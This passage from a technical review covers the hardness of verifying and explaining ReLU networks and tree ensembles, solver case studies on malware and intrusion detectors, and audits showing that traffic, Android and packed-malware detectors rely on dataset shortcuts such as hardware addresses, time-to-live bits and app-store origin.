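Neural networks with ReLU units are hard to verify for a similar reason. Each unit computes max(0, z), so it either passes its input z through or outputs zero. If each unit's behavior were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a standard linear-programming algorithm could answer the verification question quickly. But n units can combine these two behaviors in up to 2ⁿ ways.

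For example, a network might take one input x between 0 and 3 and compute the score max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). Bounding the units separately gives 0 to 3 for the first and 0 to 2 for the second, which guarantees only that the score is at least −2. Splitting the second unit into cases at x = 1 shows that the score is never negative, because it equals x when x is at most 1 and equals 1 otherwise. The first unit needs no split because its input is never negative.

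*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids most splits. The solver extends simplex, a classic algorithm for linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and then fixes the violations one at a time. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver may have to split some units to guarantee that the search ends, but it can often finish without splitting them. *Reluplex* tested the solver on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. The solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could.

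Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so listing every combination of active and inactive units would mean about 10⁹⁰ cases. But each network has only five inputs, all with a physical meaning, and engineers had written ten properties for the system to satisfy. A malware detector has thousands of inputs and no such list of requirements.

### What it takes to explain one decision

Explaining a single alert can be as hard as verifying the detector. A sufficient reason, as defined earlier, is a set of features S that settles the label of x on its own:

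for every z, c(x on S, z elsewhere) = c(x).

S is a contrastive reason if changing only the features in S can alter the label:

for some z, c(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ c(x).

In the three-tree example, the ensemble flags a file with 30 imports and an entropy of 7.5. Entropy alone is a sufficient reason for flagging it, because the whole top row of totals is positive. The number of imports alone is also sufficient, because both totals in the middle column are positive. An attacker must therefore change both features to escape, so the smallest contrastive reason contains two features. An analyst could use a sufficient reason to justify an alert and a contrastive reason to see how an attacker might avoid the next one. Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest contrastive reason when they minimise the number of changed features.

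Bassan and colleagues work out how hard several such questions are for different models. In the table below, "fast" means polynomial time, and the column for a few trees assumes that their number is fixed in advance. The entries for linear models and for unrestricted ensembles of trees show how combining simple models affects the difficulty.

| Question | One tree | A few trees | Any number of trees | One linear model | Any number of linear models |
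|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest contrastive reason? | fast | fast | NP-complete | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What share of other values keeps the label? | fast | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
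| What is a feature's Shapley value? | fast | fast | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but has no known fast way to find one. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample, such as a file that shares the values listed in a supposed sufficient reason but has a different label. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed solution may require a search through all other inputs. #P problems involve counting solutions rather than finding one. The last row covers a common way to divide a score among features, and its entries apply when the features are statistically independent.

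The proof that the first two questions are hard with only two linear models uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 9 and 14, the target is 17, and each number is the weight of a yes-or-no feature. One model votes "malicious" if the total weight is at least 17, and the other if it is at most 17. Both vote "malicious" only when the total is exactly 17, for example with 3 and 14. Deciding whether any file can get both votes therefore requires solving subset-sum. That problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so two linear models with coarsely rounded weights may be easier to explain in practice than the table suggests.

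Trees are different because an ensemble of only a few trees has relatively few combinations of leaves. Three trees with 31 leaves each have 29,791 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Making the trees smaller helps much less, since 100 trees with only four leaves each still have about 10⁶⁰ combinations. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise developers who need explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. The number of trees must be very small, because ten trees with 31 leaves each already have about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations.

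This advice conflicts with the usual idea of a readable model. An analyst may prefer shallow trees because each is quick to understand, but a solver may perform better with a few trees too deep for anyone to grasp as a whole.

### What solvers manage on security models

These results describe the worst case as models grow, so they do not predict how long a solver needs for a particular detector. A trained ensemble may look nothing like one built to encode a 3-SAT problem. The solver's success with 1,000 ordinary boosted trees shows that verification can be much easier in practice than in the worst case, but its failure on the hardened ones shows that this advantage can disappear.

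Solvers can also explain small security models exactly. Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, trained boosted trees on 20,655 network flows with 18 features each, from a version of the CICIDS2017 traffic dataset. They translated the trees into logic and used a solver to find minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction but would not if any value were removed. The detector's accuracy, precision and detection rate were between 90% and 93%. Jemaa and colleagues do not report how long the solver took, and 18 features are far fewer than the 2,568 in EMBER2024.

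They also used the explanations to attack the detector. Of 3,058 flows that the detector had flagged as attacks, it classified 2,044 (about 67%) as normal after they changed the features that the solver had identified. Correct explanations did not make the detector more robust, although the changes were to feature values and do not show that an attacker could produce the corresponding traffic.

In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) applied two general-purpose neural-network verifiers, NNV and nnenum, to malware detection. They trained three very small networks on BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign programs described by 2,381 features. One network had no hidden layer, which makes it a linear model, and the other two had one hidden layer each, with 4 and 16 ReLU units. All three were about 99% accurate. The table shows how many of 100 test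 files nnenum proved locally robust. The limit on the change to each feature is a percentage of that feature's range in the dataset.

| Features allowed to change | Limit | No hidden layer | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| All | 0.1% | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.1% | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Discrete only | 1% | 68 | 90 | 92 |
| Continuous only | 10% | 56 | 81 | 82 |

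Each check took about half a second. The 16-unit network has about 38,000 weights, but its ReLU units allow at most 65,536 on/off patterns. The number of units a verifier may have to split matters more than the number of weights.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the times. Some features record only whether something, such as a debug section, is present, and changing them by 0.1% of their range is meaningless. An attacker who adds a debug section changes that feature from 0 to 1, far outside the verified limit. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge the problem with small changes and recommend perturbing only features for which a small change makes sense. A proof limited to those features is more realistic but covers fewer attacks.

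The two verifiers also differed in how many files they could prove robust. When all features could change by up to 0.1%, NNV proved 27 files robust for the 16-unit network, and nnenum proved 34. NNV used approximate bounds in this study, so it left some cases undecided. A low count can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier's bounds were too loose.

Robinette and colleagues also tested networks that identify malware families from images in which each pixel represents a byte of the program. These networks took much longer to verify. For a network with a convolutional layer of size 16, NNV took an average of 85 seconds per image when every pixel could change by 1/255 of its range, and 710 seconds at 3/255. Nnenum took about 40 seconds in both cases. Few real attacks resemble this test, because slightly changing bytes throughout a program would probably stop it from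 working.

Newer tools attempt larger models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-tool contest that included malware classification. Its three malware networks have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. The tools had to answer 150 questions about these networks, with an average time limit of roughly 100 seconds each. MalConv is similar in size but reads up to two million bytes.

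Even the best tools sometimes run out of time. The organisers report a separate trial of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, on six image classifiers trained with methods meant to make them provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, or about 5%. On the worst of the six networks, it timed out on 14%. A vendor that wanted proofs for every file in a large test set, and again after each monthly update, would need a lot of computing time.

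Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and two of its benchmarks exist mainly to catch faulty proofs. One of them encodes 100 logic problems with known answers as neural networks. These checks have become more important now that AI systems write verification software. Vibecheck, which came second, took two months to develop with an AI coding assistant. Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while a deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, so an input very close to the threshold may get a different label from the one in the proof.

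Most of the competition's questions are local. The older standard format for stating properties could not directly express those that compare a network's outputs for two inputs, such as monotonicity, but a version released in 2026 can. The organisers used it for 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu networks, which have five input variables, so the results are weak evidence about detectors with thousands.

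### Restricting an ensemble so that proofs are fast

Developers can also choose, from the start, a model that is easy to verify. The simplest option is to use fewer trees, but this loses some of the benefit of averaging. Using the formula for forests and the same assumed correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.44 with five trees and 0.307 with 100. A boosted model with only five trees would stop before correcting many of its errors.

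Another option is to prevent the trees from sharing features. In the three-tree example, adding the lowest outputs gave a bound that was too low because trees A and B both test the number of imports. If no two trees shared a feature, an attacker could push every tree to its lowest output at the same time. The sum would then be exact, and verification would take about as long as reading the trees once.

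A milder rule is enough for local robustness. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, trees may share a feature as long as their thresholds for it are more than 2ε apart. A change to that feature can then affect at most one tree. Ensembles that follow this rule are called large-spread ensembles. Trees A and B have thresholds of 20 and 50, so they satisfy the rule for an attacker who can add or remove up to 10 imports. The rule helps little with yes-or-no features, such as whether a file has a signature. Every tree that tests such a feature uses the same threshold, so only one tree in the ensemble may use it.

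Both rules limit what the model can learn. If the 2,568 EMBER2024 features were divided without overlap, each tree would get about 25 in a model with 100 trees and about five in a model with 500. A tree could combine entropy with a missing signature only if it had both features. Part of the boosted trees' advantage comes from such combinations, so detection could fall considerably on a long list of yes-or-no features but only slightly on a few well-spread measurements.

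Calzavara and colleagues offer an alternative that leaves the ensemble unchanged. Their method calculates, without test data, regions in which no permitted attack can change the label, and the detector abstains everywhere else. The exact regions take too much computation to find for large ensembles, so the method underestimates them and the detector abstains more often than it needs to. Blocking the files on which it abstains increases false positives, but if the software lets them run, an attacker only needs to produce a file that makes the detector abstain.

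## Spurious correlations in network traffic detectors

A verifier can only check properties that someone has stated in advance. Several published traffic detectors relied on details that nobody had thought to rule out, such as part of the hardware address of the computers that generated the traffic. They still scored almost perfectly, because the test data contained the same details.

Suppose that every password-guessing attack in a dataset makes hundreds of login attempts and comes from one computer outside the network. One detector might count login attempts, while another might recognise packets that have passed through a router. Both score 100% on test data from the same recording, and the training algorithm does not favour the one that counts logins. This is called underspecification, which means that many models fit the data equally well for different reasons and the training procedure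 has no way to select the one that will work elsewhere.

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) looked for underspecification in published traffic models whose code and data were available. They built Trustee, a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate a black-box model so that an expert can see what the model may rely on.

### How Trustee extracts a tree

Trustee needs a dataset, usually the training set, and a way to get predictions from the black-box model. It doesn't need the model's parameters. Jacobs and colleagues suggest the settings below as a starting point.

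1. Trustee replaces every label in the dataset with the black-box model's prediction.
2. It draws a random 30% of the data, splits this sample into training and test parts, and fits a decision tree to the training part.
3. It finds the test items on which the tree and the black-box model disagree, and adds them to the dataset again with the black-box model's labels. Later trees are then more likely to see these difficult items.
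4. After 50 rounds of steps 2 and 3, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, measured as the F1 between the tree's labels and the black-box model's.
5. It prunes that tree to the k branches that cover the most items, with k = 10.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 ten times and returns the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped this step and extracted 50 trees from one detector, most agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of items. Adding the difficult items in step 3 made the largest trees about 20% smaller and raised their fidelity by two or three percentage points. It made no difference for models that a small tree could already imitate.

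An expert must then judge whether the tree's tests make sense. If two or three features determine almost every classification, the model may have learned a shortcut, or the problem may be easy. The expert can remove the most important feature, retrain the black-box model and extract another tree. If accuracy barely changes after several removals, the dataset probably contains many spurious correlations. The expert can also compare each feature's range with the range found in real networks.

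One shortcut is enough to show that a model is unreliable, but Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible-looking tree does not prove that a model is sound. Pruning removes rare branches, and the tree imitates the model only on the data supplied. Methods such as SHAP, which divide credit for a single decision among the features, may also identify different features as important.

### File headers in a VPN classifier

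A virtual private network (VPN) carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel. One of the models Jacobs and colleagues examined was a convolutional network that labels traffic as VPN or non-VPN from the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Its developers had reported precision and detection rates of at least 99.9% on the public ISCX VPN-nonVPN dataset.

Trustee's tree had only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, but it reproduced every prediction that the network made on the test data. None of these bytes describes the encrypted content. Each recording begins with 40 bytes of metadata. In the non-VPN recordings, an Ethernet header comes next, but about 90% of the VPN recordings have no Ethernet header and go straight to the Internet Protocol (IP) header. Byte 49 is therefore usually the protocol number in VPN samples, either 6 or 17, and part of the sender's hardware address in non-VPN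 samples. Testing whether byte 49 is at most 17 separates nearly all of the samples. Two of the computers that generated non-VPN traffic happened to have a low value at that byte of their hardware addresses, so the tree used another byte to identify their samples.

To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues altered bytes in the validation data and ran the original network on the result.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
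|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes had no effect on the network, even though the tree would then have misclassified every VPN sample. The network had learned other differences between the two kinds of header. The surrogate tree had perfect fidelity on ordinary test data and identified a shortcut in the dataset, but it did not correctly describe what the network needed. Jacobs and colleagues had to alter whole ranges of bytes before the network's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing.

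That drop may overstate how much the network depended on the headers. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin et al., 2026) points out that altering only the test data removes information and gives the model inputs unlike any it was trained on. Retraining the network on data with the same bytes removed would have separated the two effects. Even so, a dataset in which the two classes have different file formats cannot show that a model recognises VPN traffic.

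### One kind of Heartbleed attack

Heartbleed was a flaw in a widely used encryption library. An attacker sends a "heartbeat" message with an overstated length, and a vulnerable server replies with the stated number of bytes, filling the gap with whatever is in its memory. Heartbleed is one of the 13 kinds of attack in CIC-IDS-2017, the dataset Vela and Pellicer used under the name CICIDS2017.

Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on the dataset's 78 flow features, using 75% of the flows for training and 25% for testing. Some attacks were very rare, so they repeated samples from the small classes until the training set was balanced. The forest had perfect precision and a perfect detection rate on the Heartbleed test flows. The full surrogate tree had 899 nodes, far too many to read, but pruning it to three branches showed that the size of the server's largest packet was enough to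 identify Heartbleed. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets identified Heartbleed almost as well.

Unlike a hardware address, large replies are a real sign of Heartbleed. The timing is less convincing because in the recorded attacks, the attacker kept a single connection open between heartbeat messages, which made the total time very long. When Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection once the server had leaked data, the forest detected none of them.

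The new attacks still produced large packets, so the first test in the pruned tree would presumably have caught them. The forest must have depended on other features too, so the three branches explained only part of its behavior. The original perfect score was also based on only about three Heartbleed flows in the test set.

### Reading the time-to-live field

Some models use the bits of packet headers as features instead of hand-made ones. One of these, nPrintML, represents the first five packets of a flow as 4,480 features, each of which is 0 or 1, or −1 if the bit is absent. Software then selects and trains a model. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced its F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017.

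The top of Trustee's tree tested bits of the time-to-live field, a number in every packet that each router on the path reduces by one. Linux usually starts it at 64 (01000000 in binary) and Windows at 128 (10000000), so the third bit is 0 in both. After one router, the values are 63 (00111111) and 127 (01111111), and the third bit is 1 in both. The third bit therefore shows whether a packet has crossed a router, and the second bit distinguishes Windows from Linux.

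Both differences matched the labels in the dataset. The attacks came from outside the network where the traffic was recorded, and the benign traffic came from inside. Most attacks came from a Linux computer. The distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a server from many sources, came from Windows, and two bits were enough to isolate it.

Removing the time-to-live bits did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the most important fields and retrained the model, until the only input left was the optional part of the header from TCP, the protocol that manages most connections. The F1 was still 0.990. Because they retrained the model each time, the objection about unfamiliar test inputs does not apply. With thousands of features and traffic from a few computers, the model could always use another bit that happened to match the labels.

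They then tested the original model on about 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, labelled by Suricata, a rule-based intrusion detector. The sample contained 1,344 denial-of-service flows, 1,366 port scans (attempts to find open services on a computer) and 1,337 flows that raised no alert.

| Class | Detection rate (recall) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 14.3% | 12.0% | 0.130 |
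| Denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Benign | 80.6% | 65.3% | 0.722 |
| Average of the three | 31.5% | 25.6% | 0.282 |

The model had a low detection rate and a high false-positive rate, wrongly assigning about 19% of the benign flows to an attack class. It had learned to recognise port scans by the absence of a second packet, which most scans in its training data lacked. On the campus network, most scanners sent a second packet to reset the connection. Suricata's labels are imperfect, and a flow without an alert may still be malicious, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain why the model found no denial-of-service attacks.

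### Kitsune and a simple packet count

Kitsune is an anomaly detector that trains only on normal traffic and flags whatever looks different. It uses a group of autoencoders (neural networks that learn to reproduce their inputs) and treats a large reproduction error as a sign of attack. Its 115 inputs are 23 statistics, each computed over five time windows from a tenth of a second to a minute.

Kitsune's developers tested it on a two-hour recording of Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other connected devices. Trustee's tree, pruned to three branches, matched Kitsune's error scores with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. The tree used only two features, which record how many packets a device had recently sent. In this recording, the infected devices flooded the network with requests for other devices' addresses, and traffic rose to about six times its normal rate.

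Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack's requests out over time to keep the packet rate below limits drawn from ranges such as 10 to 50 packets per second. Kitsune's error scores for the attack then fell into the range for normal traffic. Some benign packets received unusually high scores instead, perhaps because the altered attack changed statistics that they shared with it.

If packet volume is such a strong signal, a much simpler detector should also work. Arp and colleagues tested this with the boxplot method, a standard way of finding outliers. They counted packets in a sliding ten-second window and calculated the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ from clean traffic. The detector flags a packet if the count for its window falls outside

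Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁).

With invented quartiles of 200 and 300 packets, for example, the normal range would be 50 to 450.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 0.1% false positives | Detection with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The packet count is easy to understand and outperformed the neural networks at both low false-positive rates, though it would probably miss a quieter infection. Arp and colleagues conclude that this experiment gives no reason to prefer the more complex detector. They do not claim that the packet count could find Mirai on a real network, where the attack would be a tiny share of the traffic, or that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks. They also noticed that all benign activity seems to stop when the attack begins, which suggests that the recording may combine separate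 sessions.

Jacobs and colleagues caution that their cases do not represent the whole field. Most published traffic models cannot be reproduced, so the researchers could study only a handful. Their technical report includes three more cases with less certain results, which they describe as likely or potential problems. Two of the four cases above used the same dataset, but the four still show how easily a standard test can give a flawed model a high score.

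### How CIC-IDS-2017 created these patterns

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded CIC-IDS-2017 over five days on a purpose-built network. Software agents imitated ordinary users, while attack tools ran from a separate network at scheduled times. A flow's label therefore correlated with the computer, operating system, network path and time of day, as well as with the behaviour. A tool that always ran the same way also left the same traces in every flow. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that even a simple decision tree could separate the malicious flows perfectly.

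Processing the recordings added more errors. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined CICFlowMeter, the software that groups the packets into flows. A TCP connection ends when both sides have sent a packet marked FIN, but the software ended the flow at the first one. The few remaining packets became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset and about half of several attack classes. They contained no attack, yet a random forest could identify which attack they came from, using details such as header length that depended on the tool.

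The labels were also too broad. The dataset's creators labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between an attacker and a victim during the scheduled period, whether or not it carried any data. Infected computers in the botnet recording tried to contact their controller, but it rejected about two-thirds of the connections. A forest trained on these flows learned to recognise the packets that reset a connection, and so detected failed connections instead of botnet traffic.

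Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows from the original packet recordings and gave a separate "attempted" label to attack flows that sent no data, which they counted as benign in their tests. The table shows the number of flows in five classes and the F1 of a random forest before and after all the corrections.

| Attack | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
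| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The average F1, weighted by class size, was 0.99 before and after the correction. Because benign flows and a few large attacks dominate the dataset, the average did not reveal the forest's failure on botnet traffic. Anyone comparing models by an overall score would have missed both the errors and their correction. The new score for cross-site scripting is uncertain, since a quarter of 27 flows is only about seven.

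Higher scores on corrected data do not mean that the detectors would work elsewhere. The packets are the same, so the data still contains the time-to-live pattern, all 11 Heartbleed flows, and about 158,000 flows from a denial-of-service tool called Hulk. Engelen and colleagues consider the Hulk attack ineffective because the version used was supposed to keep connections open but asked the server to close them. For slow HTTP attacks, however, they found that the forest had begun to use the time between packets, which an analyst would also check.

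Other audits found different faults. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and unlabelled attacks. *Network Intrusion Detection* introduces a replacement for the feature extractor CICFlowMeter, and every algorithm tested performed better on the replacement's features. Even the repaired CICFlowMeter lacks the active timeout that equipment on real networks usually applies to split a long connection into several records, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). A model trained on its output may therefore receive different numbers when a company's own equipment measures the same traffic.

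Researchers still use the dataset. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected release and leaves out Heartbleed. It also removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, after which only 7,695 port scans remain, compared with about 159,000 in the version Engelen and colleagues published. If most of the missing scans were duplicates, a random split of that version would put copies of the same flow in both the training and test sets, and a model could score well by memorising them.

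These problems also affect the comparison by Vela and Pellicer. Part of the boosted trees' small lead over the random forest could come from making better use of the artefacts.

### Pretrained traffic models

Since 2022, researchers have adapted methods from language models to encrypted traffic. In pretraining, a model learns patterns from large amounts of unlabelled traffic. It then trains on a smaller labelled set. ET-BERT and YaTC are transformers, while NetMamba uses a different sequence architecture. In most published tests, the model identifies which application or service produced the traffic, and only some tests include malware. On VPN traffic, *ET-BERT* (2022) reports an F1 of about 0.92 after training on only 10% of a set with 500 samples per class.

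Pretraining does not remove shortcuts from the labelled data. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) reassessed several pretrained models in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* and found that they performed poorly once the shortcuts were removed. Only their own model, Pcap-Encoder, learned a useful representation of the traffic, but they doubt that such a complex model is practical.

Some of the inflated scores come from the way researchers split the data. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) finds that packets from the same VPN or non-VPN flow can appear in both the training and test sets. These packets share addresses, ports and counters, so a model can match a test packet to its flow without learning anything about the service. Yu and colleagues measured the effect by changing how many packets each flow contributed. A random split and a split that kept flows together gave nearly the same result with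 one packet per flow, but when all packets were included, the random split gave scores almost 18 percentage points higher on the VPN data.

Even when all packets from a flow are kept together, the same computers can appear on both sides of the train-test split. Yu and colleagues therefore also put all flows started by one computer on the same side. They compared the pretrained models with a linear model that takes the packet fields as text input. USTC-TFC, the other dataset in the table, includes malware traffic. The scores are F1 averaged equally over the classes.

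| Dataset | Split | Linear model | YaTC | NetMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCX VPN | random flows | 0.502 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| ISCX VPN | separate computers | 0.189 | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| USTC-TFC | random flows | 0.978 | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| USTC-TFC | separate computers | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.754 |

On the VPN data, YaTC's lead over the linear model fell from 28 percentage points to about four when the models were tested on computers that were not in the training data. Much of the pretrained models' apparent advantage seems to have come from recognising computers they had already seen. The drop does not measure shortcuts alone, however, because a service may behave differently on an unfamiliar machine, which can make the task harder for legitimate reasons. The linear model is also hard to interpret, since it has 10,000 features, but it is far simpler than the networks.

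A more controlled experiment suggests that the models rely on addresses. Yu and colleagues varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test data. As this share rose from none to all, ET-BERT's accuracy increased by 32 percentage points and the linear model's by 33. When they hid the addresses and ports, the increase was only about eight points.

Hiding addresses only in the test data is a less reliable way to tell whether a model needs them than also hiding them in the training data and retraining. When Yu and colleagues set the addresses to zero only in the USTC-TFC test data, YaTC's F1 fell from 0.994 to 0.884. When they also set them to zero in the training data and retrained the model, its F1 recovered to 0.995. On a different dataset, ET-BERT's F1 fell from 0.824 to 0.043 and recovered only to 0.353 after retraining. ET-BERT may have needed the addresses,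 or the altered packets may have been too different from those used in its pretraining.

YaTC's recovery shows that it didn't need addresses, but it may have switched to another shortcut, as nPrintML did without the time-to-live field. Yu and colleagues found that the destination port alone was highly predictive in a random split of the VPN packets, yet removing it from a model with all the other fields lowered the score by only 0.1 points. A field can therefore provide a shortcut even when removing it barely changes the score.

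Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, who developed Trustee, take a harsher view of the newer models. Their editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, covers nine models from eight papers published between 2017 and 2023, including ET-BERT and YaTC. They judge none of the models credible and trace every failure to the training data. The editorial was not peer reviewed and draws on an informal search for papers with near-perfect scores and reproducible results, so it cannot show how common the problem is. They also concede that a decision tree cannot imitate every black-box model well.

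Trustee still depends on an expert who knows what the bytes mean, and newer methods try to automate part of that work. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes a statistical search for fields that match the labels because of how the traffic was recorded. For example, the optional timestamp in TCP headers can identify a mobile application in one dataset but becomes useless if a device randomises it or turns it off. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues instead compare a model's behaviour on its training data and on a separate verification dataset. That comparison can reveal a shortcut only if the verification dataset lacks it, and privacy concerns make varied, well-labelled recordings of real networks hard to obtain.

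## Spurious correlations in malware and source-code detectors

Most of the traffic models that learned to recognise particular computers or file formats were black boxes, but linear models can learn shortcuts too. One example is Drebin, the Android malware detector that aged about as well as a neural network in the time-ordered tests.

### App stores in Android data

Researchers often take Android apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. Arp and colleagues found that about 80% of the apps in the collection come from Google Play, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores this difference gets benign apps mostly from Google Play and malicious ones mostly from Chinese stores.

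Arp and colleagues measured the effect by building two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina, to one dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They then trained linear models on Drebin's features and on those of another detector, Opseqs. The false-positive rates below follow from the other figures if the test data kept the 10:1 ratio of benign to malicious apps.

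| Features | Source of malware | Detection rate | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese stores | 96.4% | 96.8% | about 0.3% |
| Drebin | Google Play | 84.6% | 93.0% | about 0.6% |
| Opseqs | Chinese stores | 88.3% | 82.2% | about 1.9% |
| Opseqs | Google Play | 73.4% | 71.3% | about 3.0% |

Drebin's detection rate fell by 12 percentage points while its false-positive rate roughly doubled, so the detection rate would have fallen further if the false-positive rate had been held fixed. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most of the apps are benign.

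The web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most strongly towards "benign". It indicates which store an app came from and has little to do with what the app does.

Malware that gets into Google Play may be harder to detect, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. When Arp and colleagues took both benign and malicious apps from a single Chinese store, Drebin detected 80.1% of the malware from Anzhi and 76.2% from AppChina, less than it did on Google Play. Drebin detected malware from the Chinese stores easily only when the benign apps came from somewhere else.

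Because Drebin is linear, finding the shortcut only required sorting the weights and recognising the address, with no need for a surrogate tree or altered test data. Although the model was readable, the training algorithm still gave the address a large weight because the address predicted the label in the training data.

Whether the store is a shortcut depends on the detector's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, separates correlations created by data collection from those that exist in the world. If Chinese stores do carry more malware, a scanner for phones that install apps from many stores could reasonably treat the source as weak evidence, but that evidence would be useless to a company that vets apps for one store.

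### Packed programs

Packing poses a similar problem for Windows malware. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it in memory when it runs. Malware authors use packers to evade signature-based detection, and software companies use them to prevent copying. *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti et al., 2020) reports packing in 75% of the malicious programs and as many as 50% of the benign ones in a security vendor's files, so packing is only weak evidence of malware.

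A random forest trained on 3,956 unpacked benign programs and 3,956 packed malicious ones detected 96.2% of the malware in new files of the same two kinds, with a 2.6% false-positive rate. On packed benign programs, the false-positive rate was 23.4%, which would not have been found with a test set that lacked such programs.

Aghakhani and colleagues then packed the programs themselves with nine widely used packers, so that they knew which packer had produced each file. In one experiment, they trained the forest on benign programs packed with four of the packers and malicious programs packed with the other five. For testing, they swapped the two groups of packers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, but the forest's accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, depending on how the packers were grouped. It had learned to recognise the packers and used them to label the programs.

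Including packed benign programs in the training set reduced false positives. When the training set had none, the forest flagged 99.8% of the packed benign programs in the test set as malware. When all the benign training programs were packed, using the same nine packers as the malware, it flagged 16.0% of them and missed about 11% of the malware.

Packers leave traces of the original program that a static detector can use. Many experts had assumed that packing hides all such traces, so they expected a worse result than this one. Most packers, for example, keep a header field that records which compiler built the program. Using this field alone, a random forest correctly labelled 89% of programs packed with Themida, a commercial packer. However, such traces do not describe a program's behaviour, and their meaning can change with the packer. Malicious programs declared more initialised data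 than benign ones when packed with some packers, and less when packed with others.

The forest also had trouble with packers that were missing from its training data. Aghakhani and colleagues left out one packer at a time and tested the forest on that packer's files. The detection rate stayed above 95%, but the false-positive rate varied widely:

| Packer left out of training | False-positive rate |
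|---|---|
| Petite, MPRESS, Themida, PELock | 5% to 7% |
| UPX | 11% |
| Obsidium | 17% |
| tElock | 44% |
| PECompact | 47% |
| kkrunchy | 83% |

This happened partly because the forest relied on leftover data, such as version information, that most packers preserve but kkrunchy strips out. A forest trained on all nine packers detected only about 58% of the packed malware collected from real use, at a 7.3% false-positive rate. Many malware authors write their own packers, so this result is probably closer to what a defender would see.

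Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program, to test whether a random forest could still detect malware when none of the original content was readable. It was right 72.7% of the time. The benign programs in the collection happened to be larger than the malicious ones, and encryption does not hide a file's size. When the researchers removed size and entropy from the features and chose the remaining features from a balanced sample, accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than guessing.

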